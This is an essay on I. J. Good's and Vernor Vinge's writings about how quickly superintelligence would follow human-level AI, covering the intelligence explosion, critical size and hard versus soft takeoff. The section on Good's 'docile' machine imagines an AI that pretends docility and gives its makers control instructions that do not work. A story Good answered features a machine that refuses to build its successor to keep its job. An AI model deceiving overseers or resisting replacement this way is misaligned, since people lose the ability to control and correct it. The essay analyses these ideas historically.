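# I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge on how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI

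## The two authors, their texts and the question of time

I. J. Good, a British statistician, and Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, are the usual sources for the idea that machines would pass from human-level intelligence to something far beyond it almost at once. Good's best-known statement dates from 1965 and Vinge's from 1993. Both thought that a capable enough machine could take over the work of improving machines, and that progress would then no longer depend on how fast people think.

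Human-level AI is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that a capable person can do. Superintelligence is a machine that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The transition time is the time between the two. Good and Vinge's most quoted texts contain little about the transition time, although both men are known for saying it would be very short, and in a sense they did. Good's 1965 paragraph gives no duration, and he gave his only reason for expecting a short transition in a lecture more than six years earlier. Vinge's 1993 essay mentions hours only in a parenthesis about another author's story, and he gave his own figures in hours later.

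### The authors

Irving John "Jack" Good (1916–2009) earned his doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge. According to The Guardian's *Irving John "Jack" Good*, he worked his first shift at Bletchley Park on 27 May 1941, in Hut 8, where British codebreakers were attacking German naval ciphers. He was the main statistician there under Alan Turing, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. After the war he helped design the Manchester Mark 1, an early stored-program computer, and then worked for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. From 1967 he was a professor at Virginia Tech. His lifelong subject was probability, understood as a degree of belief. Cox (2013), in *Good, Irving John [Jack]* also describes his taste for publishing what he called partly baked ideas and his work advising Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

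Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) published his first story in 1965, according to Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024). He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full time. Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died* lists *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *Rainbows End* among his novels. Vinge came to the subject of superintelligence partly through his fiction, because he could not write a believable story set a century ahead if machines more intelligent than people were going to exist by then.

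### Good's writings, 1951 to 1965

Turing had voiced a version of the idea in a radio talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible, and judged that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to outstrip human powers. He did not say how long. One of the programme's regular panellists was Max Newman, the mathematician who had recruited Good to Manchester after the war.

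Good's first statement on the subject is in his 1951 review of Douglas Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines*. He wrote that a machine would probably cross the line between being a man's intellectual inferior and being his superior if it could do its own programming. The sentence, which the website Stafforini reproduces, has a single threshold, with no range of rough equality between inferiority and superiority. Good was describing ability, though, and did not mention time.

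Good gave the lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* on 17 December 1958 at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. IBM issued the text (Good 1959) on 2 June 1959, which is why people date it to that year. Most of it concerns the anatomy of the cerebral cortex and the perceptron, an early artificial neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed. Good turned to the future only in the last two pages, where he wrote that a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. He expected "only a very short transition period" because of how large he thought a mechanical brain must be before it is useful.

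*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) grew out of two talks, one at a conference in Los Angeles in October 1962 and the other at an engineers' meeting in January 1963. Good finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. Most of the long paper is a theory of how brains store and recall meaning, but the second section opens with the paragraph that made it famous. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is slightly stricter than superintelligence because it allows no exceptions. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and this would begin the runaway process Good called an "intelligence explosion".

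In the 1965 paper, Good also responded to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that nobody needs a machine with a man's intelligence because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone able to build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. This is the closest the paper comes to measuring the gap between human-level intelligence and ultraintelligence, and it leaves open how long crossing that gap would take.

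Good attached three references to his sentence about the explosion: the 1951 review, the IBM lecture, and an essay on the social implications of artificial intelligence from an anthology he had edited. A reader who followed them would have found the phrase "very short transition period" in the lecture.

### Vinge's writings, 1983 to 2008

The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of the mathematician, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. Ulam wrote that humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence is Ulam's summary of the conversation. It doesn't mention intelligent machines, so it gives no estimate of how quickly superintelligence would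 follow human-level AI. Vinge thought von Neumann had in mind ordinary progress, very fast but still made by people, whereas Vinge considered the creation of something smarter than people essential to the singularity.

In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, Vinge said he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He then wrote a column of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular science magazine. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The column predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and compared what lay beyond to the centre of a black hole. Vinge complained mostly as a novelist that a writer who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a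 nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

Ten years later NASA invited Vinge to speak at its VISION-21 symposium, held on 30 and 31 March 1993. His paper for it, Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, is the one most people cite. He used "Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which existing models of the future fail. Nothing has to become infinite. He quoted Good's paragraph at length but dropped its three references without marking the omission, so readers who first met Good there had no pointer to the IBM lecture.

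Vinge added notes to the essay in 2003, and a later anthology printed them with it. In these notes, Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, distinguished a hard takeoff from a soft one, terms that the 1993 text does not contain. A hard takeoff is a transition lasting hours or days, with little or no warning. A soft takeoff is slower, but Vinge's definition of it varied. In the 2003 notes it takes decades or perhaps more than a century, while in his slides for a 2005 conference, Vinge (2005), *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, it takes years. None of these definitions covers a transition of four months, although nothing makes four months less likely than four days.

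The last of the main texts is Vinge (2008), *Signs of the singularity*, an essay for a June 2008 special issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, Vinge imagined a research group whose experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours.

### Two questions about time

When will human-level AI arrive? And how long will the step from there to superintelligence take? People often run these together, and a word like "soon" makes it easy, because it can answer either. A forecast can be wrong on one and right on the other:

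- Forecast: human-level AI in 2000, superintelligence a month later. Outcome: 2040, and a month later. The date is forty years out and the duration is exactly right.
- Forecast: human-level AI in 2040, superintelligence a month later. Outcome: 2040, and twenty years later. The date is exactly right and the duration is hopeless.

Sorting the authors' own statements in this way shows how much more they committed themselves on the date.

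| Text | When? | How long? |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A "really useful" artificial brain in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 | "Very short"; no figure |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, within the twentieth century | No statement |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | "Shortly thereafter"; no figure of his own |
| Vinge, notes of 2003 | The same range | Hard or soft takeoff, left open |
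| Vinge, 2005 | No year given | Hard or soft takeoff, with the hard one plausible and perhaps likely |

Good's dates were wrong. Counted from the lecture, his first guess ran from about 1972 to the end of 1988, and the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. He had made the first guess conditional on success within a hundred years, which he thought "odds on". Neither failure is evidence against a short transition, because no one has observed a slow one. Vinge's range runs until 2030. He still stood by it in July 2010, when friends were asking him whether the Singularity was on schedule, as Vinge (2010) reported in notes for a talk. The Singularity's arrival on schedule would confirm his date but not how long the transition took.

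Vinge based his date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. That trend may show when machines will match the raw power of a brain, but it cannot by itself show how quickly such a machine would produce a much better one. For that, he needed an argument about what happens once the machine is doing the research.

The date of human-level AI and the speed of the transition to superintelligence are not wholly independent. In 1993 Vinge thought that the software would probably be tricky, with many false starts, and that self-aware machines would therefore arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He did not say how this would affect the transition, but a later arrival might make it shorter. The longer the software took, the more spare computing power would be available when it worked, and the faster the first human-level machine could run.

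Good and Vinge also measured different intervals. Good's short period of 1959 runs from "having no very good machine" to having a great many exceedingly good ones, so it begins below human level, perhaps well below, and includes building the machines in quantity. Vinge's "shortly thereafter" runs from human equivalence to beings that are more intelligent, which need not mean far more intelligent. He similarly told the writer Kevin Kelly, in a remark that Elon University reproduces, that once machines are as smart as humans, it is a small leap to imagine machines smarter than any human soon afterwards. In 2003 he used a different end point, superhuman control of events. A machine could edge past the best human mathematician within a week of matching an average one, then need ten years to leave everybody far behind. "Shortly thereafter" would then be true even though the transition time was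 long.

### Why the length matters

A transition lasting years rather than hours would leave people time to find and correct mistakes. The mistake that most worried Good was giving the machines the wrong aim. He said in the IBM lecture that whether the explosion led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on the machines, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. If the designers got that aim slightly wrong, somebody would have to notice the machine behaving oddly, work out why, persuade colleagues that the fault was real, and change the design before the machine's successors inherited it. People could do this many times in five years, but in a hundred hours, just over four days, they might not do it once, and they would be working against a machine that was growing more capable.

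Vinge made the same distinction in his later texts. He saw reasons for hope in a soft takeoff, which would allow planning and careful experiment. He compared a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake and thought it might well be beyond any rational planning. The worst version he could think of came at the end of an arms race between two states.

A late date also gives people time, and fifty years of preparation would surely make up partly for a two-day transition. But people preparing in advance have no human-level machine to study, and some faults may show only when one is running. A slow transition also does not guarantee that anyone uses the time. Vinge believed that competition would keep driving progress even if every government understood and feared the danger.

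Good wanted the transition to last longer than he expected it to. He called it especially important to work on simulating intelligence with ordinary general-purpose computers, arguing that this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

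## Good's argument that machines would design better machines

Good's argument starts from the idea that designing a machine takes intelligence, so a machine with enough intelligence could design machines too. He gave different answers in 1951, 1959 and 1965 about how much intelligence would be enough, and he set the bar highest in the most widely quoted of the three texts. This matters for the transition time because an argument that starts from a machine far above human level can't be used to estimate how long it will take to get there from human level.

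### Three starting points

Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, used self-programming to separate machines superior to people from machines inferior to them. In 1951 a programmer had to write out every step of a calculation in advance, so a machine that programmed itself would have had to work out the steps from a description of the job. A program that can rewrite itself might use each improvement to find the next one, but Good had not yet drawn that conclusion, and his sentence on the subject does not mention a chain of machines.

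Language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text, provide a rough test of this threshold. By 2025 they routinely wrote working software from plain-English descriptions, but they were better than people at some things and worse at others. If the threshold were as sharp as the sentence suggests, they would have become people's intellectual superiors at about that point. Good could reply that doing one's own programming also means deciding what to change, and people still made most of those decisions in 2025.

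In his 1959 lecture, Good argued that a good enough machine would design a better one, leading to an "explosion". After that, he wrote, people will hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and will no longer need to work. He didn't define "good enough". Presumably he meant good enough at designing machines, which is a narrower skill than human-level AI requires, since a machine might design excellent circuits and be hopeless at history or law. If so, the explosion could start before human-level AI exists. Muehlhauser (2012), in a timeline of the idea, describes the lecture as giving a mechanism for a rapid transition from artificial general intelligence (roughly, human-level AI) to a dangerous takeover by machines. This is more definite than what Good wrote, since he left the starting level vague and considered Utopia possible as well as extermination.

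By 1965, Good was starting his argument from a much more capable machine. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so nobody can object that an ultraintelligent machine might be bad at it. This definition made his argument more certain, but the argument now explained less of the progress from human-level AI to superintelligence.

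### The 1965 paragraph in six steps

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good's 1965 paper with the basic argument that each generation of machines would create a more intelligent one. Written out, the paragraph runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. (This is Good's definition.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
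3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. So it can design machines better than itself.
5. Those machines can do the same in their turn, which makes an intelligence explosion and leaves human intelligence far behind.
6. So people need invent nothing after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

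Good combined the third and fourth steps in the phrase "even better machines", but a machine that designs better than people do may not be able to design one better than itself. Somebody can be the best watchmaker in the world and still have no idea how to make a better watchmaker. But Good assumed that people would design the first ultraintelligent machine, which supports most of this inference. If people can design a machine of that quality, a machine that designs better than they do should be able to design at least another as good. If better designing leads to better machines, it should be able to design a superior one.

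A remark much later in the paper suggests how much room for improvement there might be. Good thought that money and complexity could replace ingenuity, so that a carelessly designed machine of about 10 trillion components might be as intelligent as a well-designed one of about a billion. If people build the careless machine first, a very skilled designer could match it with one ten-thousandth of the components and use the rest to make something better. If they build the economical machine first, they will already have made the easy gains, and a better machine will be harder to design.

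The argument has a weak spot, though. People might reach the first machine largely by trial and error, as Good expected. He wrote that the design would come from successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment, and he worried that without better theory the amount of experimentation might be prohibitive. A machine far cleverer than its makers would presumably need fewer experiments than they did, but each one might take just as long. Whether the improvements then speed up or slow down depends on how long each redesign cycle takes compared with the one before.

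The larger difficulty in estimating a transition time from Good's paragraph is that his argument starts with a machine already far better than the cleverest person at all intellectual work. Human-level AI does the intellectual work of a capable person, so the transition from human level to superintelligence is over before his first premise becomes true. The explosion he described would further improve machines that already far surpass people.

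Good's argument would have been harder to make if he had started from a machine of human-level intelligence. A machine equal to one capable engineer can do one engineer's work, and no single engineer has ever designed a mind superior to their own. Designing one would take many such machines, a much faster one, or a long time. Chalmers treats the move from human-level to greater intelligence as a separate step. According to an online summary of his paper, *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”*, he uses "AI" for machines of human-level intelligence and "AI+" for machines of greater than human level. In these terms, Good assumes a machine well above the minimum for AI+.

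The six steps also include no durations. All of them would still be true if each new machine took thirty years to design. The only adverb of pace nearby is "gradually", in Good's response to a science-fiction story about a machine that refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that this difficulty could be overcome, since the machine could gradually improve itself out of all recognition by acquiring new equipment.

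Good's description of the first ultraintelligent machine includes some slow steps. It would learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does. A human instructor would do much of the teaching, and Good thought the machine should have something like eyes and limbs for this purpose. He wanted it to be good at ordinary language so that the instructor could teach it rapidly and it could later teach the instructor rapidly, but he did not say how rapidly. If a machine needed even two years of schooling before anyone could tell whether its design was an improvement, the first redesign would take at least that long, unless the machine could copy what its predecessor had learned.

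### The last invention and the docile machine

Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". People could still invent things for pleasure, but they would no longer need to. He added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the sentence often omit this condition, a practice criticized in a book extract on Gizmodo, and Good omitted it himself when he repeated the claim in the paper's conclusions.

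Good's condition is odd because it relies on the machine to explain how to control it, when one would expect the designers to work that out before switching it on. This makes sense if controlling something far cleverer than its makers is too hard for them, but they then depend on the machine's advice when they have least reason to trust it. A docile machine would give them honest instructions, but one that was only pretending to be docile could give them instructions that did not work, and they might well be unable to tell the difference. The builders therefore have to make the machine docile before they rely on its advice, and Good did not explain how they would do this.

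Good opened the paper with the opposite worry: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He did not set out his reasons in one place, but in the section on the machine's value he wrote that it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He added that machines might be able to solve both the social problems they created and those "created by microbes and men", apparently meaning disease and war. Good gave the first of the talks on which the paper was based in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, although he did not mention the crisis.

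In the same passage he acknowledged that the human race might become redundant. He also asked whether a machine could feel pain, and whether people ought to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it became obsolete. He thought people would fear and respect such machines and perhaps even love them, and wrote that all this seemed to him "very real and urgent". Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers. Late in life he came to doubt the earlier paper's opening sentence, though a three-page report from March 2005 under his name, held in Virginia Tech's archive, still begins with it.

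A person could want the machine early and still want the transition to be slow. Somebody in 1963 could have hoped for a first useful machine by 1970, to deal with war and disease, and then for another thirty years to learn to live with the machines before any of them surpassed people altogether. Good feared that the transition would be fast, and he gives his reason in the last paragraph of the lecture.

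### Critical size

Good's entire argument for speed is two sentences long. He thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was "somewhere near to the critical size". If so, he wrote, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having many superb ones.

Good did not say what the critical size was, and he had not used the term earlier in the lecture. He seems to have borrowed it from nuclear physics, which would fit with the "explosion" of the paragraph before. In a small lump of uranium, a chain reaction dies out because too many neutrons escape through the surface, but once the lump passes a critical size, each splitting atom sets off more than one other on average and the reaction grows rapidly.

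The idea may come from a remark a page earlier, where Good was listing reasons to doubt that anybody could build an artificial brain. He mentioned the large number of neurons in the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he put at about five billion, and added in brackets that the chimpanzee has almost as many. If that is right, an engineer who had built an artificial chimpanzee would have done nearly all the work of building an artificial person, at nearly all the cost. The machine would be unable to read, but a little more of the same material would enable it to do physics.

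Even if the premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone. A threshold explains why useful machines would appear suddenly, but not why they would then get much better in a short time. Aircraft had such a threshold, because a plane with nine-tenths of the lift it needs stays on the ground. The Wright brothers crossed it in 1903, but the first jet airliner didn't enter service until 1952.

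Good's argument depends on both halves of his lecture. Because of the threshold, nobody builds middling machines, so the world doesn't get used to them. Once somebody crosses it, machines begin designing better machines. This requires an artificial brain that has just become useful to be already able, or nearly able, to design its own successor. Good seems to have assumed this. But an artificial brain might become useful for answering letters well before it became useful for designing brains, and the transition would then include the time between the two.

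Good drew on the same premise when he advised simulating intelligence on general-purpose computers, which he distinguished from imitating the physiology of the brain. To simulate intelligence, a researcher picks an activity that requires it, such as playing draughts or proving a theorem in geometry, analyses it, and writes a program for it. Good reported that this had already met with "some limited success". He didn't explain how this approach would lengthen the transition, but the reason is probably that even small projects would be worthwhile, since a program that can only do geometry is still of some use. People would meet a long series of partly intelligent machines, each a bit better than the last, and could get used to them.

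### What the machine would cost and what it would be worth

The 1965 paper has no critical size in it. It does have several remarks about money and effort, and they point the same way.

In the lecture, Good had priced a good enough machine at $100 million. In 1965 he estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost $100 billion, at ten dollars for each artificial neuron, which implies ten billion neurons. To decide whether this was worth paying, he used C. F. Carter's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. An ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more, so Good suggested a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do that much harm instead of good.

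Good doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of a Keynes, which was £100 million, or about $280 million at the exchange rate then. This would have paid for less than one per cent of his artificial neurons. On these figures, a gambler should be willing to spend the money for a one-in-a-billion chance of success, if the machine's value were sure to be positive. Good joked that even this sum might be hard to raise without first building the machine.

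Two of his other guesses make the approach to ultraintelligence look short. One is that a machine of ordinary human ability could be ultraintelligent for double the cost. The other comes from a passage about babies. Good thought that a baby's early feat of making sense of the world, which it shares with animals, is more remarkable than anything it learns later. If that is correct, he wrote, the builders of an ultraintelligent machine will have most of the hard work behind them once they have a machine as intelligent as an ape. (He must have been measuring different things, the price of a machine in one place and the effort of finding out how to build it in the other. Measured on a single scale, the two guesses would make the ape more expensive than the man.)

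In Good's account, the research pays off only once machines surpass human intelligence. Most of the research goes into reaching an artificial ape, which would have no buyers. The artificial man that comes next is uneconomical because human workers are cheaper. Doubling the budget then produces a machine worth a million Keyneses. A sponsor who had paid for the research would therefore be unlikely to stop at human level, and the transition might last only as long as it takes to build a second, larger machine.

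If an ultraintelligent machine is "double the cost" of a human-level one, the delay between them depends on the price of computing and the laboratory's budget. If the price halves every two years, roughly the pace that the industry kept up for decades, a laboratory on a fixed budget could afford the ultraintelligent machine two years after the human-level one. A laboratory that could find twice the money would not have to wait for prices to fall. In neither case would the delay be only hours or days, unless the larger machine had already been built.

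Good gave no evidence for the factor of two. The best argument for it is biological. Keynes's brain was presumably about as large as his neighbours' and used about as much energy, so a small difference in construction can produce a very large difference in achievement. But that is a comparison between people, and Good needed a machine that far surpasses the cleverest of them. No brain has ever done that, so there is no example from which to estimate the cost.

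Good was wrong to expect that engineers would have to reproduce the abilities people share with apes before they could reproduce much of what is special to people. By 2025 language models wrote competent essays and programs, while no robot could match an ape at getting around an unfamiliar forest and finding food. Good may still have been right that the ape's abilities are harder to reproduce.

### Useful machines below human level

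Artificial neural networks are the fair test of whether a mechanical brain is useless until it is nearly complete, since they descend from the perceptron that Good was lecturing about. Calculators, databases and search engines were useful for decades, but they don't settle the question because Good would hardly have called them brains.

By mid-2025 hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots every week. A chatbot is a language model, a very large artificial neural network, that a person can talk to. People used chatbots to write letters, translate, look things up, study for exams and above all to program, and many companies paid for them. In 2026 people gave them longer tasks to do on their own, particularly in software. Yet none of these systems could do the full range of intellectual work a capable person can do. For example, a model that solved a hard problem in competition mathematics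 might miscount the chairs in a photograph.

Good's premise, as he wrote it, is very hard to reconcile with what has happened since. Machines became really useful, commercially and to a large part of the world's population, well before they matched people in every area. The world also got the long series of partly intelligent machines, each better than the last. Even counting only from the end of 2022, when chatbots reached a mass public, that series had lasted four years by the end of 2026.

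Good himself had begun to move away from the premise by 1965. He wrote that until somebody built an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from people and machines working in very close partnership. His example was a chess player who supplied the imagination and used a computer for routine calculation. He expected the feats of such partnerships by about 1980 to encourage large grants for further work. A machine that contributed to those feats would clearly be useful, even though it was far smaller than a brain.

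He still has some good replies. First, his premise was about mechanical brains, and he said that simulation on ordinary computers would make the transition longer. Today's neural networks run as programs on mass-produced digital processors. In that respect developers took the approach he recommended, and the result has been gradual, as he said it would be. This reply only half works, because he had in mind programs for activities that people had analysed, such as geometry and chess. A language model is a brain-like network that learned its skills without anyone analysing them, which is much closer to what he meant by a mechanical brain.

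Good could also say that "really useful" meant useful enough to take over the design of machines. That kind of work does seem to have something like a critical point. Suppose that machines do half of the work of designing their successors instantly, while people do the other half at the usual speed. The whole job then takes half as long. If machines do 90% of the work, the job takes a tenth as long, and at 99% it takes a hundredth, so the nine percentage points after 90% speed up the work by the same factor as the first 90 did. The pace stops depending on people only when they do none of the work. A laboratory could therefore use AI everywhere for years with a useful but limited gain, then see most of the acceleration as machines take over the last of the human work.

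This is the best defence of Good, and it keeps part of his idea of a short transition. But it requires giving up the claim that the machines are useless beforehand, and with it the picture of a world that has no very good machines one year and a great many the next. It also assumes that the machines do their share of the work instantly, but testing a design takes time whoever does it.

Good gave no figure for "very short". He had opened his lecture with two thousand years of devices to aid thought, from Aristotle's logic onwards, and on that scale ten or fifteen years is very short. If exceedingly good machines are everywhere by 2035, a historian could say that Good was right and that people were right to find the change sudden. That outcome would not support a hard takeoff, which would have to be over within days.

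The early usefulness of AI weakens Good's reason for expecting a short transition. The interval he had in mind, from no very good machine to very many, has already grown to years. The later part of it, from human-level AI to superintelligence, could still be quick for reasons he did not give. AI's early usefulness may even shorten that part. Because AI made money early, companies built large data centres and hired many researchers before human-level AI arrived, and the first human-level machine will have both to work with.

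### Fast components and the need for many of them

Good's estimate of electronic speed also seems to support a fast intelligence explosion. In the lecture, Good thought that within ten years electronic units might work perhaps a million times as fast as neurons. A human mind sped up a million times would do a year's thinking in about half a minute, and it is easy to imagine a machine that fast producing an explosion within days.

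Good was considering whether anyone could build an artificial brain at all, and he did not draw this conclusion. Against the possibility, he cited the large number of neurons, which the million was meant to offset, and the long time and wide area over which evolution had worked. In its favour, he cited fast, reliable and cheap components, the wastefulness of natural evolution compared with intelligent selection, and people's ability to examine their own conscious thoughts.

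Figures in Good's 1965 paper show that a computer handling its pulses one at a time might use up its whole speed advantage in imitating the brain's many neurons. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire and recover, so it can fire at most a thousand times a second. A component a million times faster could manage a billion pulses a second. But five billion neurons at their top rate would fire five trillion times a second, so the computer would be five thousand times too slow, even if a single pulse could do the work of a whole neuron. Each neuron also has thousands of synapses, the junctions where it meets other neurons, and one speaker had told Good that the number was 300,000. If every synapse needs its own pulse, the computer is too slow by a factor of millions.

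Good concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of artificial neurons working simultaneously. Wiring them together looked expensive, so he suggested giving them tiny radio transmitters and receivers. Two neurons would be connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and the machine would learn by improving the tuning.

The radios never caught on, but Good was right about working in parallel. The processors that run neural networks now do many thousands of calculations at once. He was too hopeful about the speed of each processor. In the lecture he predicted the million-fold advantage by the end of 1968, and in the 1965 paper he wrote that large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses a second by 1980. Desktop processors reached that speed in 2000. The forum post *Are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ML* dates the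 first one with three billion cycles a second to 2002, and suggests that step-by-step processing may already be running into fundamental limits.

Good was not entirely certain that parallel working was essential. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain must spend much of its capacity duplicating work, and a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations. How many it needs matters a lot for the transition. If a machine can match a person with a small fraction of the brain's operations, the first human-level machine could think much faster than its makers from the day they switch it on. If it needs nearly all of them, the speed of its parts will only make up for having too few, and it will think at about the pace of a person.

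### Good's dates

Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, multiplied or divided by one and a half. This gave a range of 13 years and four months to 30 years, with a central estimate of December 1978. Because he expressed the error as a factor instead of a number of years, the range extends ten years after that date but less than seven years before it.

If the chatbots of late 2022 were the first really useful artificial brains, the wait was about 64 years, more than three times Good's middle guess. He had allowed for it to be one and a half times as long as he guessed. He had also bet that somebody would succeed within a hundred years, and he would have won that bet with about 36 years left.

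Good forecast in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which had almost 38 years left when he wrote the first draft in April 1963. The forecast was cautious, since "more probable than not" can mean 51%, and someone who makes many forecasts at 51% should be wrong nearly half the time. Good spent his life on the theory of probability and presumably chose the words with care. Still, the forecast was far off. In December 2000 no machine surpassed people even at ordinary conversation, and a quarter of a century later there was still none that surpassed everyone at everything.

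By 1970 Good had made his date a little less specific. He divided computers into thirteen generations, the last five of which had not yet arrived, and cited his earlier argument for an ultraintelligent machine "within a few decades", without mentioning the century. Near the end of the century, others proposed later dates. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) used estimates of the brain's processing power and of when hardware would match it to argue for superhuman artificial intelligence within the first third of the next century. He wrote this in 1997, so the end of his range was about 36 years away, almost exactly as far off as Good's had been in 1963.

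## Vinge's 1993 argument from the rise of humankind

Vinge's 1983 column in *Omni* already contained the main prediction of the 1993 essay, that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. "Soon" refers to when this would happen. In the passage that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces, he called the change a transition but did not say how long it would last. He compared it to a black hole because nobody could see into it, not because of its speed.

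Vinge was more certain that the change would come than how. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of predictions of this kind, quotes him as writing that the means "cannot yet be predicted" and were "not important". *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes the column and gives the mechanism as recursive self-improvement, in which people design an AI that can improve its own design, and each improved version produces the next one faster. That is close to Good's argument, but it fits poorly with a column whose author thought the means unimportant.

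In the 2001 interview, though, Vinge said it had occurred to him on the 1982 panel that if anyone ever achieved human-equivalent intelligence, "very soon things would be very different", because the creative impetus would no longer come from people.

### Four routes and a date

By 1993 Vinge did care how superhuman intelligence would arise, and he listed four ways it could. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might wake up, together with their users, as a single superhuman entity. The links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect. He took the number of routes as another reason for confidence, since any one would be enough.

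The number of routes is less help in estimating a transition time, because only the first, through computers, passes through human-level AI. A network of a million people has no stage at which it is only equal to one capable person. Somebody with a computer link starts at human level and improves by however much each new link adds. Biologists who altered an embryo would have to wait about twenty years for the resulting person to start work. Vinge claimed only for computers that superhuman intelligence would soon follow human-level intelligence, and he made that claim in parentheses.

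The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge added in his 2003 notes that the fourth does too, indirectly. The hardware trend was his main reason for expecting greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years, so Vinge added the range of 2005 to 2030 to keep his prediction from always being thirty years off. The thirty years ended in March 2023, about seven years before the end of that range.

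Predicting a date from a hardware trend requires knowing how powerful a brain is. Vinge described an August 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, where opinions on this differed widely. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do much more computing than people generally believed. If so, Vinge wrote, computers might fall short by as much as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of a thousand in 20 years and by a factor of ten billion in about 66, so hardware would match the brain by about 2012 on the first view, but possibly not until 2058 on the second.

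Most of the participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's range for greater-than-human intelligence was almost the same, even though he expected software to lag behind hardware. If the majority was right about hardware, his range left very little time for that lag.

### "Shortly thereafter"

Vinge noted that most of the controversy about AI was over whether anyone could create human equivalence in a machine. If people could, he saw "little doubt" that they could construct more intelligent beings "shortly thereafter". He gave no reason in that sentence.

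As computing gets cheaper, a laboratory can run the same human-equivalent program faster. How much this achieves depends on how fast the first machine is. Vinge mentioned the possibility, which he called far-fetched, that somebody would build a human equivalent on hardware weaker than a brain by accepting that it would be slow. If hardware speed doubled every two years, a machine that thinks at a tenth of human speed would need between six and seven years to reach human speed.

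There is probably nothing special about human level that would make progress stop there, but progress can still pass through the human range slowly. A chess program first beat a person in a tournament game in 1967, and it took another thirty years for a computer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion in a match. Vinge could fairly reply that chess programs did not write their own successors.

Vinge was more careful about this step than some of his interviewers. Kelly (2010), in *Singular Visionary*, an interview first published in *Wired* in 1995, introduced him as believing that machines were about to rule the human race as humans have ruled the animal kingdom. In the remark that Elon University reproduces, Vinge called his vision "very narrow" and made it conditional on success in building human-level AI. He described a small leap "to imagine" smarter machines, which is easier than building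 them.

Vinge's next step resembles Good's. He wrote that progress will be much more rapid when greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and that there "seems no reason" why this progress should not include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". His argument covers much more of the range between human-level AI and superintelligence than Good's 1965 argument does, because it requires only a machine that is more intelligent than people, not one that already far surpasses everybody.

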